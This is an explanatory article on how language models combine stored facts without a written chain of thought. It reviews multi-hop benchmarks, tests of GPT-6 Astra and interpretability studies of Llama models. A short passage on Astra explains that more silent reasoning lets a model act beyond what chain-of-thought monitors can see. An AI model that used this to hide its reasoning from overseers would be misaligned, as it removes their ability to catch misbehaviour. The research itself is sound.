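# How language models infer facts that no training document states

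## What it means for a model to know something no document says

A large language model is a program that produces text, trained on a very large collection of documents. Many of its correct answers are stated in one of those documents, but it infers others that no document states, either by combining facts from separate places or by learning a pattern from many observations. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, and much of their work on it involves ruling out simpler explanations, such as memory and lucky guessing.

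People reason this way too. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, compared the titles of two sets of medical papers by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (2019). One set was about fish oil and the other was about Raynaud's disease, in which cold sets off spasms that cut the blood flow to the fingers. Patients with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily, and fish oil contains a fatty acid (EPA) that reduces both the viscosity and the clumping. No paper had put these findings together until Swanson did, and he proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

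He called such things "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning findings that anyone can read but that are split between fields whose researchers are unaware of each other. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes the pattern: one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and nothing published links A to C. Someone who reads both can infer the missing link, though Bekhuis adds that it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, tested the link between fish oil and Raynaud's in a double-blind trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Only patients with primary Raynaud's (the form with no underlying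 illness) benefited. There was little follow-up. Some fifteen years later, Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on the link and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and the last reported no significant effect in a related syndrome.

Swanson's conclusion was plausible but not certain, because blood viscosity could have turned out to be irrelevant to the attacks. Tests of language models mostly avoid this uncertainty by using questions whose answers follow strictly from the facts, so anyone can mark a model's answers right or wrong. Swanson also had both sets of titles in front of him, whereas a language model in training never does.

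### How a model holds facts

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first, long training on a huge body of text, the network gets a stretch of text and has to predict each next token. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's output. Anything the model retains from a document is stored as changes to those weights, and the model can't look the document up afterwards. Fine-tuning, a later and shorter training on a small chosen set of text, works the same way. Unless an author has already brought the two topics together, neither kind of training puts a document about Raynaud's beside one about fish oil, and the model can connect them only through its weights.

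A language model passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers produced by the one before it, and the last yields the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. To write a longer reply, the model adds the new token to its input and runs again, repeating until the reply is complete. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, can therefore reason over many passes and use the text it has already written. If a model answers immediately, researchers call the result a latent answer, and any reasoning behind it has to happen between the first layer and the last.

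Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, describe the task in its simplest form. The model has stored "the mother of a is b" and "the birthplace of b is c", and the question asks for the birthplace of the mother of a. To answer in one pass, the network has to retrieve b, which does not appear in the question, and then use b to retrieve c. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked inside small networks that had learned to do this and found that the lower layers retrieved the first fact and the upper layers retrieved the second.

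Because of this split, the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second lookup. In a standard transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, each layer has its own weights, and the computation has already passed the lower layers by the time the second lookup happens. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes b down and then looks up c in a fresh pass that starts again from the bottom layer. This is probably the simplest explanation of why a model that knows two facts often fails to combine them without writing out the intermediate step, though the next experiment suggests it may not be the whole explanation.

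*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes two-hop tests in which both facts were in the prompt, so the network did not have to retrieve either from its weights. The prompt held three people's birth years, three statements that one person shared a birth year with another, and a question. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what the largest ones can do. It suggests that the silent second step is hard in itself, apart from the difficulty of storing a fact in the right layers.

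### Out-of-context reasoning and its two forms

The standard example comes from *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by Owain Evans (2026) of the research group Truthful AI. The question is who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that may write out its steps can write that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year, then give his name. If a model has to answer immediately and still gives Cela's name, it has presumably combined the two facts inside its forward pass, and only this counts as out-of-context reasoning.

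The term has more than one definition. Berglund and colleagues first defined it in 2023, and *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises their definition as the ability to recall facts from training when the prompt does not contain them. Evans defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the model's context. By Evans's definition, a long sum done without written steps counts, even though all the numbers are in the question. Experiments on stored knowledge must meet two conditions: the premises appear only in the training data, and the model does not write out its reasoning. The birth-year test above fails the first condition, and the Swift question answered in steps fails the second.

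The Swift question is a two-hop question, which a model answers by chaining two single facts, each one stored relation between two things. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) name the parts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Taylor Swift is the head entity, Cela is the answer entity, and 1989 is the bridge entity, which the two facts share. The question describes the bridge ("the year that Taylor Swift was born") without naming it. In Swanson's case, the bridge was blood viscosity.

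In the other, inductive form, the model has to infer a hidden fact or rule from many training examples that each carry a little evidence about it, because no pair of facts yields the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between various known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". The model could then report that City 50337 was Paris, though no single document was enough to identify it.

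The two forms probably differ in when the inference takes place. Evans assumes that the model infers the answer to the Swift question during the forward pass. With inductive reasoning, part of the inference may happen during training, because storing one fact (this city is Paris) is a compact way to fit thousands of distances. Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence for this. They put the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the model essentially failed on three of their five tasks. They argue that if the model can't work out the hidden fact from documents in its prompt, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to be recalling memorised examples and working it out in a single pass. This evidence is indirect. The prompts held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used thousands, the model could not write out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better from the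 prompt than GPT-3.5 in preliminary runs.

The timing matters when a developer corrects one of the facts in a model's weights. If the model works out a conclusion from that fact each time, the conclusion should change along with the fact. If it drew the conclusion during training and stored it separately, the old conclusion can remain after the correction. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason to find out whether models compose facts or store many of the conclusions.

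### Why most conclusions go unwritten

Storing every conclusion that follows from a set of facts would take a lot of capacity, because the number of conclusions grows quickly with each hop. An invented world of 200 entities, each with 20 relations to others (mother, employer, birthplace and so on), contains 200 × 20 = 4,000 single facts. Each fact ends at an entity that has 20 facts of its own, so there are 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 two-hop conclusions. A third hop brings 1.6 million. In general, *n* entities with *k* relations each give *nk* single facts and *nk*² two-hop conclusions, so the ratio between them is *k*, however many entities there are.

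Researchers build test worlds in which every entity has the same number of relations. Wang and colleagues gave each entity 20. Zhang and Chen gave each of 500 entities 10, which makes 5,000 single facts and 50,000 two-fact chains. Real knowledge is patchier, and a chain stops wherever the next fact is missing. In an example from *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), three stated facts linking four entities support only two deduced facts. Adding two entities and two stated facts brings the deduced facts to six, against five stated. Multiplying facts by relations per entity therefore gives a fair estimate of the number of chains for well-documented people and places, but a poor one for obscure ones.

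Most of these conclusions also interest nobody, so nobody writes them down. Wren counted the intermediate terms that Raynaud's shared with everything else in the medical literature. When he ranked everything that shared at least one term by that count, fish oil came 1,025th.

A network with a limited number of weights can handle 80,000 conclusions in two ways. It can memorise them alongside the 4,000 facts, for a total of 84,000 items, or it can store only the facts and chain them when needed. Wang and colleagues point out that the second method never requires storing more than twice the number of single facts, here 8,000 items, even if the upper layers need their own copy of every fact. Training that penalises large weights ought eventually to favour the second method. Whether it does depends on the training text, and ordinary text states only a scattered few of the conclusions that would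 push a network that way.

### Three rivals to inference

A correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence of inference by itself, because a model can get there without any. Most obviously, a training document may state the answer. Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether one does, and says only that the Swift example is *probably* not memorised. That caution is reasonable, because an encyclopaedia's entry for 1989 might well list the year's famous births and its Nobel laureates on the same page.

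Another possibility is that the model associates two names because they often appeared together, whatever the relation between them. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is an American film star, so her name also appears near "United States" in many documents that have nothing to do with the Olympics. Sometimes part of a name is enough. If a question depends on which country the University of Washington is in, the model hardly needs to know where the university is, because "Washington" already suggests the United States.

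A model could also answer the same question correctly by guessing. "United States" is a very common answer to questions that ask for a country, so a model that ignored Johansson altogether could still produce it.

Yang and colleagues use the term "shortcuts" for the last two. By their criterion, a shortcut is available if the model is still likely to answer correctly when part of the question is missing, such as Johansson's name or the words about her birth. The term also fits a memorised pairing of question and answer, since that skips the inference too. By their count, 85% of the questions in one earlier test set were open to shortcuts. Their own set keeps only questions whose head and answer never appear together in a very large sample of public documents.

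### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Tests of deployed models on real facts give the most direct evidence about the systems people use. They can show whether ordinary pretraining produces the ability to combine facts without anyone aiming for it. However, most developers keep their training data private, so testers can make it unlikely that a model memorised an answer but can't rule it out.

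Studies of a model's internals give evidence of how it reached an answer, which a score does not. Wang and colleagues, for instance, replaced one internal state partway through a pass with the corresponding state from a different question, and checked whether the prediction changed. If changing the state that holds the bridge changes the answer, the model was using the bridge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies of large models, which found that the first lookup often succeeds but the higher layers then don't use the result.

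Fine-tuning on invented facts rules out a memorised answer, because nobody had written anything about City 50337 before the experimenters did. But it doesn't reliably show how much of the ability pretraining produces on its own. Yang and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate more and use its knowledge less efficiently, so the method itself may cause a failure.

Small models trained from scratch give the cleanest results, since the researchers wrote every sentence of the training text and know exactly which conclusions it leaves out. But these experiments are artificial in more than their toy facts. Zhang and Chen point out that earlier studies of this kind trained the network to predict only the final answer, whereas a real language model has to predict every token. When they trained their own networks to predict every token, accuracy on the hardest questions,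 those whose facts had never appeared in any two-hop training sentence, either never rose or rose and then fell back.

Researchers can search the training data to check whether a model could have read a fact rather than inferred it. If a document states the fact, there is no need to suppose that the model inferred it. Finding no such document is weaker evidence, because a document can express the fact in words that the search does not match. Developers can go further by removing the documents that state a fact, training a model on the rest, and then asking the model about it. Treutlein and colleagues studied inductive reasoning out of concern that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact, such as one about making a pathogen, and still leave enough hints scattered through ordinary laboratory protocols for the model to work it out.

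## Tests of deployed models on questions about real facts

The most direct way to test whether a model can combine two facts is to ask it a question that needs both. A model may answer wrongly because it never learned one of the facts, or because it knows both but fails to combine them, so testers also ask about each fact separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" If a model can name the friend (Thierry) and give Thierry's date of birth but still gets the combined question wrong, it has failed to combine the two facts.

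### Measuring the compositionality gap

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions and also asks for each of the single facts behind them. The model gets both single facts right for 800 of the questions, and it answers 240 of those 800 correctly. Its compositionality gap is the share of the 800 that it gets wrong, which is 560 questions, or 70%. The calculation excludes the other 200 questions, for which the model got at least one of the single facts wrong. The model may answer a few of these correctly, but probably by luck or through a shortcut.

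Press and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 and applied it to the GPT-3 family of models. The larger versions of GPT-3 knew more single facts, but the gap stayed at roughly 40%. In the worked example, suppose a larger model knows both facts for 900 of the 1,000 questions and answers 270 of them correctly. Its score on the two-hop questions rises from 24% to 27%. A tester who looked only at that score would report progress, but the model combines the facts it knows at the same rate as before, so the gap is unchanged.

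Karmim and colleagues cite later studies that found the gap in models newer than GPT-3, from the Claude, Gemini and Mistral families. They also cite one suggesting that greater size can make the gap worse, because a larger network has more room to memorise answers. They add that nobody outside the companies can diagnose the cause in these models, because the developers do not disclose the training text. Outside testers can measure the gap, but they can't check, for instance, how often the training documents combined facts of the kind in question.

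The measure also depends on what counts as knowing a fact. A tester who asks for each single fact only once will count some lucky guesses as knowledge and miss some facts that the model would have given if asked in another wording. Lucky guesses make the gap look larger than it is, since a model can't reliably reason from a fact it doesn't know.

Shortcuts, by contrast, inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a model answers 240 of 800 questions correctly, and still answers 60 of those 240 correctly after the tester deletes the person's name. Dropping those 60 questions from both counts leaves 180 right answers out of 740, which lowers the rate from 30% to 24%. The correction can be much larger on a test set with many easily guessed answers.

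### Closing off the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built their 2024 test set, SOCRATES, to exclude such successes. They chose relations and facts so that the question would not reveal the answer, then applied two further filters.

One rule is that a question's head entity and its answer must never appear in the same public document. A question is removed even if the two appear only in unrelated paragraphs of one page, which is much stricter than checking whether some document states the conclusion.

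The other filter removes questions whose answers a model could probably guess from part of the wording. This has to be done separately for each model, since models may differ in their most likely guess for "which country?"

Famous people appear in documents alongside almost everything, so the questions that pass such a strict filter probably tend towards combinations that nobody has had reason to write about. That suits a test of inference, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often a model correctly answers an ordinary user's two-hop questions.

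Without a chain of thought, the best models combined two facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity linking them was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The same models did far better when they could write out the steps, so they knew the facts but had trouble combining them without doing so.

An average score over both kinds of question would not reflect how well models do on either. In 2024, models would have seemed able to make these inferences if tested mostly on country questions, but hardly able to if tested on year questions. The Nobel Prize question about Taylor Swift is one of the hard ones because its intermediate fact is a year.

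One guess is that countries are so much easier because ordinary text gives a network a lot of practice with them. An article about a person often mentions the capital, language or currency of the person's country without naming the country, whereas few articles go from a person's birth year to other events of that year. This would fit the results, but it is hard to check with commercial models, for the reason Karmim and colleagues give.

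### Chains that run through numbers

By the end of 2025, the hard kind of question had become much easier for models. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt wrote new questions in which the bridge is usually a number. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year you get by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. Another asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. The questions are deliberately artificial, so that a document is unlikely to connect, for example, Pushkin with that flower.

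Greenblatt took other precautions against spurious success. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appear so often that a model can treat them as another name for the man. A question that uses such a phrase requires one fewer step than it seems to.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
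| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, and GPT-4 did so on three-hop questions too. Newer models did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

These figures are shares of all the questions, including those for which the model lacked one of the facts, so they don't measure the compositionality gap. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop set to facts he thought better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, which suggests that many of its failures came from gaps in its knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. His best explanation, held with low confidence, is that Gemini is unusually good at obscure facts about award winners, so the easier set gave it no advantage.

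The scores also depend on the prompt. For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro results in the table, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% instead of 60% on two-hop questions and 18% instead of 34% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% instead of 31% on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The filler gives the model more positions in the text at which to compute before it has to answer, though it adds no information about the question and no layers to the network. A tester who used plain prompts would have considerably underestimated how well these models can combine facts.

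Greenblatt also tested Opus 4.5 with the facts in the prompt, as tables that listed every possible value for each hop. When the question and tables were repeated, the model chained two or three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. The small transformers in the birth-year test did only slightly better than chance on a similar task, so a model of Opus 4.5's size evidently does not have the same difficulty. Opus 4.5 can follow a chain silently, without writing out the steps, when the facts are in the prompt, but its accuracy falls to chance by the fourth hop when it has to recall them from its weights. Greenblatt notes that the table version requires no knowledge of the facts, since the model only has to match strings, so it tests just the ability to take steps silently.

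The other experiment compared facts that a model can look up at once with facts it has to look up one after another. In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to compose facts without a chain of thought, and he proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Neither fact depends on the other, so a model can look them up at once. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model has to finish the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro got that right about 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did.

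Greenblatt then wrote many questions that asked for a sum and many that asked for the element with that atomic number. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on the sums and 7.3% on the elements, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%. Both models presumably know the periodic table very well, so missing knowledge can't explain drops this large. The comparison measures the effect of adding one dependent step about as cleanly as a test on real facts can.

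The Gemini results have a weakness because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of the model's reply, which usually makes it go straight to the answer, and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. He thinks this unusual prompt may have made the model perform worse than it can. He also sees a small chance that the service he used to access the model sometimes dropped the reasoning from the reply. In that case, the model did reason before some of the answers counted as given without reasoning, and the scores are too high.

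### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within weeks several groups reported that it could do much more without a chain of thought than earlier models. The most direct evidence on real facts is also the most informal. A researcher wrote 24 questions, most of them needing several steps, and put each one at least 20 times to Astra and to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 540 answers per model. The researcher instructed the models in the prompt to give the final answer as the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

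The most useful of these questions form a series. The shortest asks which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor whose name Belgrade's international airport bears. To answer it a model has to find the inventor, count the letters and find the element. The longer versions replace the starting point with a description of it. "Belgrade" becomes the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, then "the Danube" becomes the longest river through Ulm, and finally "Ulm" becomes the city where Albert Einstein was born. (The researcher kept the answers out of the post so that future models would not train on them.)

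| The question starts from | Steps | Samples per model | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20 | 20% | 0% |

Each question contains the one above it, so the drop from row to row comes from the added step. This is clearest in the last row, which adds only Einstein's birthplace. That fact is well known, and a model that can trace Ulm to the right element 62% of the time almost certainly knows it. But when Astra had to recall it first, its accuracy fell to 20%. This looks like a limit on the number of steps. Greenblatt measured the same pattern in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, where it appeared a few steps earlier.

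The step from the Danube to Ulm barely lowered accuracy, and with 50 samples the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The city and the river may be so closely associated that naming one is nearly as good as naming the other, as with the 17th US president and his name.

By the researcher's rough estimate, Astra can answer questions of four or five hops that include a fairly rare fact or two, and Sol can answer questions of two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. But one question gave both models a short enciphered message with its solution and asked them to decode a second message in the same cipher, and neither ever succeeded.

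Twenty per cent of 20 samples is only four right answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Asking the same question 20 times also measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how it would do on similar ones, so the series is in effect one example. The researcher chose the questions, did not check each single fact separately, which measuring the gap requires, and called the study less systematic than others. Memorised answers are less of a concern here than almost anywhere else, though, because the researcher made up many of the questions on the spot. Astra might still skip a step on some of them, for example by guessing a likely capital, but guessing alone is a less plausible explanation for its getting the right element every time for Belgrade.

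The researcher did not think Astra was reasoning out of sight, partly because it got the hardest questions wrong. A person who knew the facts could answer any of them quickly, so a model that was secretly writing out its steps should have solved them all. Still, outside testers have to rely on an instruction in the prompt and on the count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company has no current plans to offer customers a setting with reasoning turned off. OpenAI does have that setting internally, and it describes the set of tasks that Astra can do without reasoning as "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models. The set includes tasks that demand an immediate number, which leave no room to write out steps in the answer.

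A larger set of tests supports the same conclusion. *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, assembled a suite of benchmarks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran 37 of these benchmarks on Astra and compared the scores with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. On the "n-hop lookup" task, GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while Astra scored 100% with chains of up to ten hops.

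That figure needs careful interpretation because ten hops is far more than Astra managed in the Belgrade series. "Lookup" probably means what it does in Greenblatt's table experiment, where the prompt gives the links and the model only has to follow them, though the write-up of the Astra results does not specify this. If the task required recalling ten facts from the weights, a perfect score would be very hard to reconcile with 20% on a chain of six. It's safer to take the result as evidence that Astra can perform many more silent steps in a row, without assuming that it can recall a new fact at each one.

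The rest of the suite supports this. Astra's largest gains over GPT-5.5 came on tasks that need many dependent steps and little stored knowledge:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Crossword clues | 14% | 24% |
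| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Sudoku doesn't fit the pattern, since it needs plenty of steps and Astra barely improved on it.

*Think Fast* summarizes such scores as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.5's time horizon without a chain of thought was 3 minutes. Astra's is estimated at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated Astra's time horizon at 30 minutes on mathematics alone, and OpenAI says the institute's work suggests an increase of about an order of magnitude.

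Astra's time horizon is hard to estimate because it scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it begins to fail. A direct fit gave 2.5 hours, with practically no upper limit. To get a more sensible estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the benchmarks on which Astra was near perfect, they got 9 minutes, which they think is probably too low. One reader objected that the 19-minute estimate was mainly a result of the assumed zeros. The objection is fair, but a horizon of several hours is hard to believe for a model that scores 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle.

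The tests also differed in smaller ways. Astra got a different system prompt from the other models, ran on its lowest reasoning setting instead of with reasoning off, and answered each question once, where GPT-5.5 had answered eight times. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gain from 44% to 100%. The time horizon is best treated as a rough indication that something has changed, and the individual scores as the evidence. Even the lowest estimate of Astra's horizon is above the roughly 7 minutes that *Think Fast* forecast for 2028.

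Developers care about this partly because they read models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that when a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has to rely mostly on the model's actions.

### Recurrence or general ability

Reports about Astra's design, published two days before the release, offered a possible explanation for these results. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes a report in the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had built part of the model as a looped transformer, a network that passes its input through the same layers several times before it emits a token. If the report is right, Astra can do extra computation between written words.

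OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the statement and takes it to mean perhaps three or four loops, but that is a guess. The statement would fit an ordinary transformer with more layers equally well. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to admitting that the model uses some. Pachocki promised more detail on the architecture later.

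The argument for recurrence is that a loop runs the lower layers again after the model has found the bridge, so the model can still use a second fact stored only in those layers. The researcher behind the Belgrade questions came to favour this explanation, and added that a loop can carry forward much more information than a single written token. On this view, a modest increase in total depth could greatly increase the number of facts a model can chain, because each pass offers another chance to retrieve one.

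OpenAI's public statements lean against an architectural explanation. Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the architecture isn't what made Astra better at controlling its chain of thought, and adds that this control has grown along with the ability to work without one. This evidence is indirect, because a correlation between the two abilities doesn't settle what produced either of them. The researcher took OpenAI's position to be that Astra is simply more intelligent, and objected that this is hardly an explanation, since some specific mechanism has to let the network retrieve and use more facts before it answers.

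The objection is a strong one, but some evidence supports the general-ability account. Before Astra, scores on Greenblatt's two-hop questions had already risen from 10% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the *Think Fast* horizons had steadily lengthened. Better training can plausibly teach a network to finish the first lookup earlier, or to store more facts where a second lookup can reach them, without any change to its basic design. Astra also improved on puzzles, which require little retrieval. That fits better with loops helping by adding steps of any kind than with loops helping mainly by giving a second chance to retrieve stored facts.

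Depth alone might not be enough. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions a rough rule from the *Think Fast* experiments on open models: 1.3 times as many layers goes with a doubling of the time horizon without a chain of thought. By that rule, a network twice as deep would handle tasks about six times as long, and a tenfold gain would require about 2.4 times the depth. The rule has confounders, and nobody knows whether repeating the same layers helps as much as adding new ones. Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much Astra and Sol differ in depth.

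The clearest test of the two explanations would be to run Astra on the same questions with different numbers of loops. If the chain from Einstein to the element broke a step earlier with each loop removed, recurrence would explain much of the model's success, whereas if the scores barely changed, training would explain it. Only OpenAI can run that experiment on Astra, but researchers can do a version of it on open models by looking inside the network to see whether the model retrieves the first fact too late to use it in finding the second.

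## What happens inside a model that answers in two steps

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on a question and record every number it computes on the way to the answer. Most of what researchers know about silent two-step answers comes from such open models, mainly versions of Meta's Llama from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 70 billion weights. These models are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, so the findings explain why two-step answers were so unreliable a few years ago better than they explain why Astra's are more reliable.

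### Reading a state and replacing one

While a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Every layer adds something to these states. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each state separately. A token's state therefore can't depend on the tokens that follow it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

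The logit lens applies that last step to the state at an earlier layer. Suppose *x* is a token's state after layer 20 of 32 and *W* is the output matrix. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens computes softmax(*Wx*), where *Wx* gives the scores, called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The model computes its real output with the same formula, using *x* from the last layer. If the lens gives "John" a high probability at layer 20, the state at that layer already contains something that points to John.

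The lens can miss things, because earlier layers may represent the same information differently from the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave implausible readings on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A newer method, Patchscopes, has the model describe the state in words. The researcher writes a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends in a placeholder, then replaces the placeholder's state with the one under study. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the state encodes Lennon.

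Both methods only read a state. To find out whether a state affects the answer, researchers change it, most often by activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this as overwriting some of a model's internal states with states saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one token's state at one layer with the saved state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that state carried the information about which landmark it was, and if the answer stays "Rome", the information was elsewhere. Researchers repeat this for many layers and tokens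 to locate the information.

### One question, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used these methods on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions and dropped any that a model could still answer when "Imagine" or "performer" was missing. For each of six models, they then compared the questions it got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both single facts.

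They concentrated on the last token of "Imagine", where the model has read the whole description of Lennon, and the final "is", where it has to give the answer. The table shows the average layer at which each stage first appeared in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Stage | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
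| Information reaches the final token | 10.15 | 7.45 |
| The answer is readable at the final token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model succeeds, the stages come in the expected order. It identifies Lennon at "Imagine" in the early layers, this information reaches the final token a little later, and Ono's name appears there a few layers after that. Some of the evidence for the middle stage comes from an experiment in which Biran and colleagues blocked information from passing from "Imagine" to the final token for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

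When the model fails, it identifies the bridge about three layers later than when it succeeds, and the information reaches the final token sooner. On average, the final token receives the information from "Imagine" before the model has identified the song's performer.

The evidence for this explanation of wrong answers is clearer in Llama 3 8B than in the other models. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge became readable slightly earlier in failures than in successes. The averages also cover only the questions where the researchers could detect the stage.

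### A readable bridge may go unused

Biran and colleagues could read the bridge at "Imagine" in 46% of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and in 46% of those it got wrong. For Pythia 6.9B the figures were 75% and 78%. So finding the bridge inside a model does little to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It also doesn't show that the model used the bridge to reach a correct answer. The model might represent Lennon at "Imagine" because the two names often appear together, but get Ono from a separate association with the song.

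In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether models retrieve the bridge and whether they use it. They ran three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 questions of 52 kinds. In one question, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

To test retrieval, they used the logit lens at the end of the description to measure the probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They then replaced "Superstition" with another singer's song, "Thriller", and measured it again. In comparisons like this one, the original song would give the higher probability only about half the time if the model were not identifying the singer. The original song gave the higher probability 71% of the time in the model with 7 billion weights, 72% with 13 billion and 78% with 70 billion, each at the layer where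 the effect was strongest.

To test whether the models used the bridge, the researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the probability of Wonder's name. They then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They compared the full set of probabilities over possible next tokens, so the test works even if the model has the mother's name wrong. The nudge moved the answer closer 64%, 65% and 61% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were better at retrieving the bridge but no better at using it, which matches the constant compositionality gap that Press and colleagues found in GPT-3.

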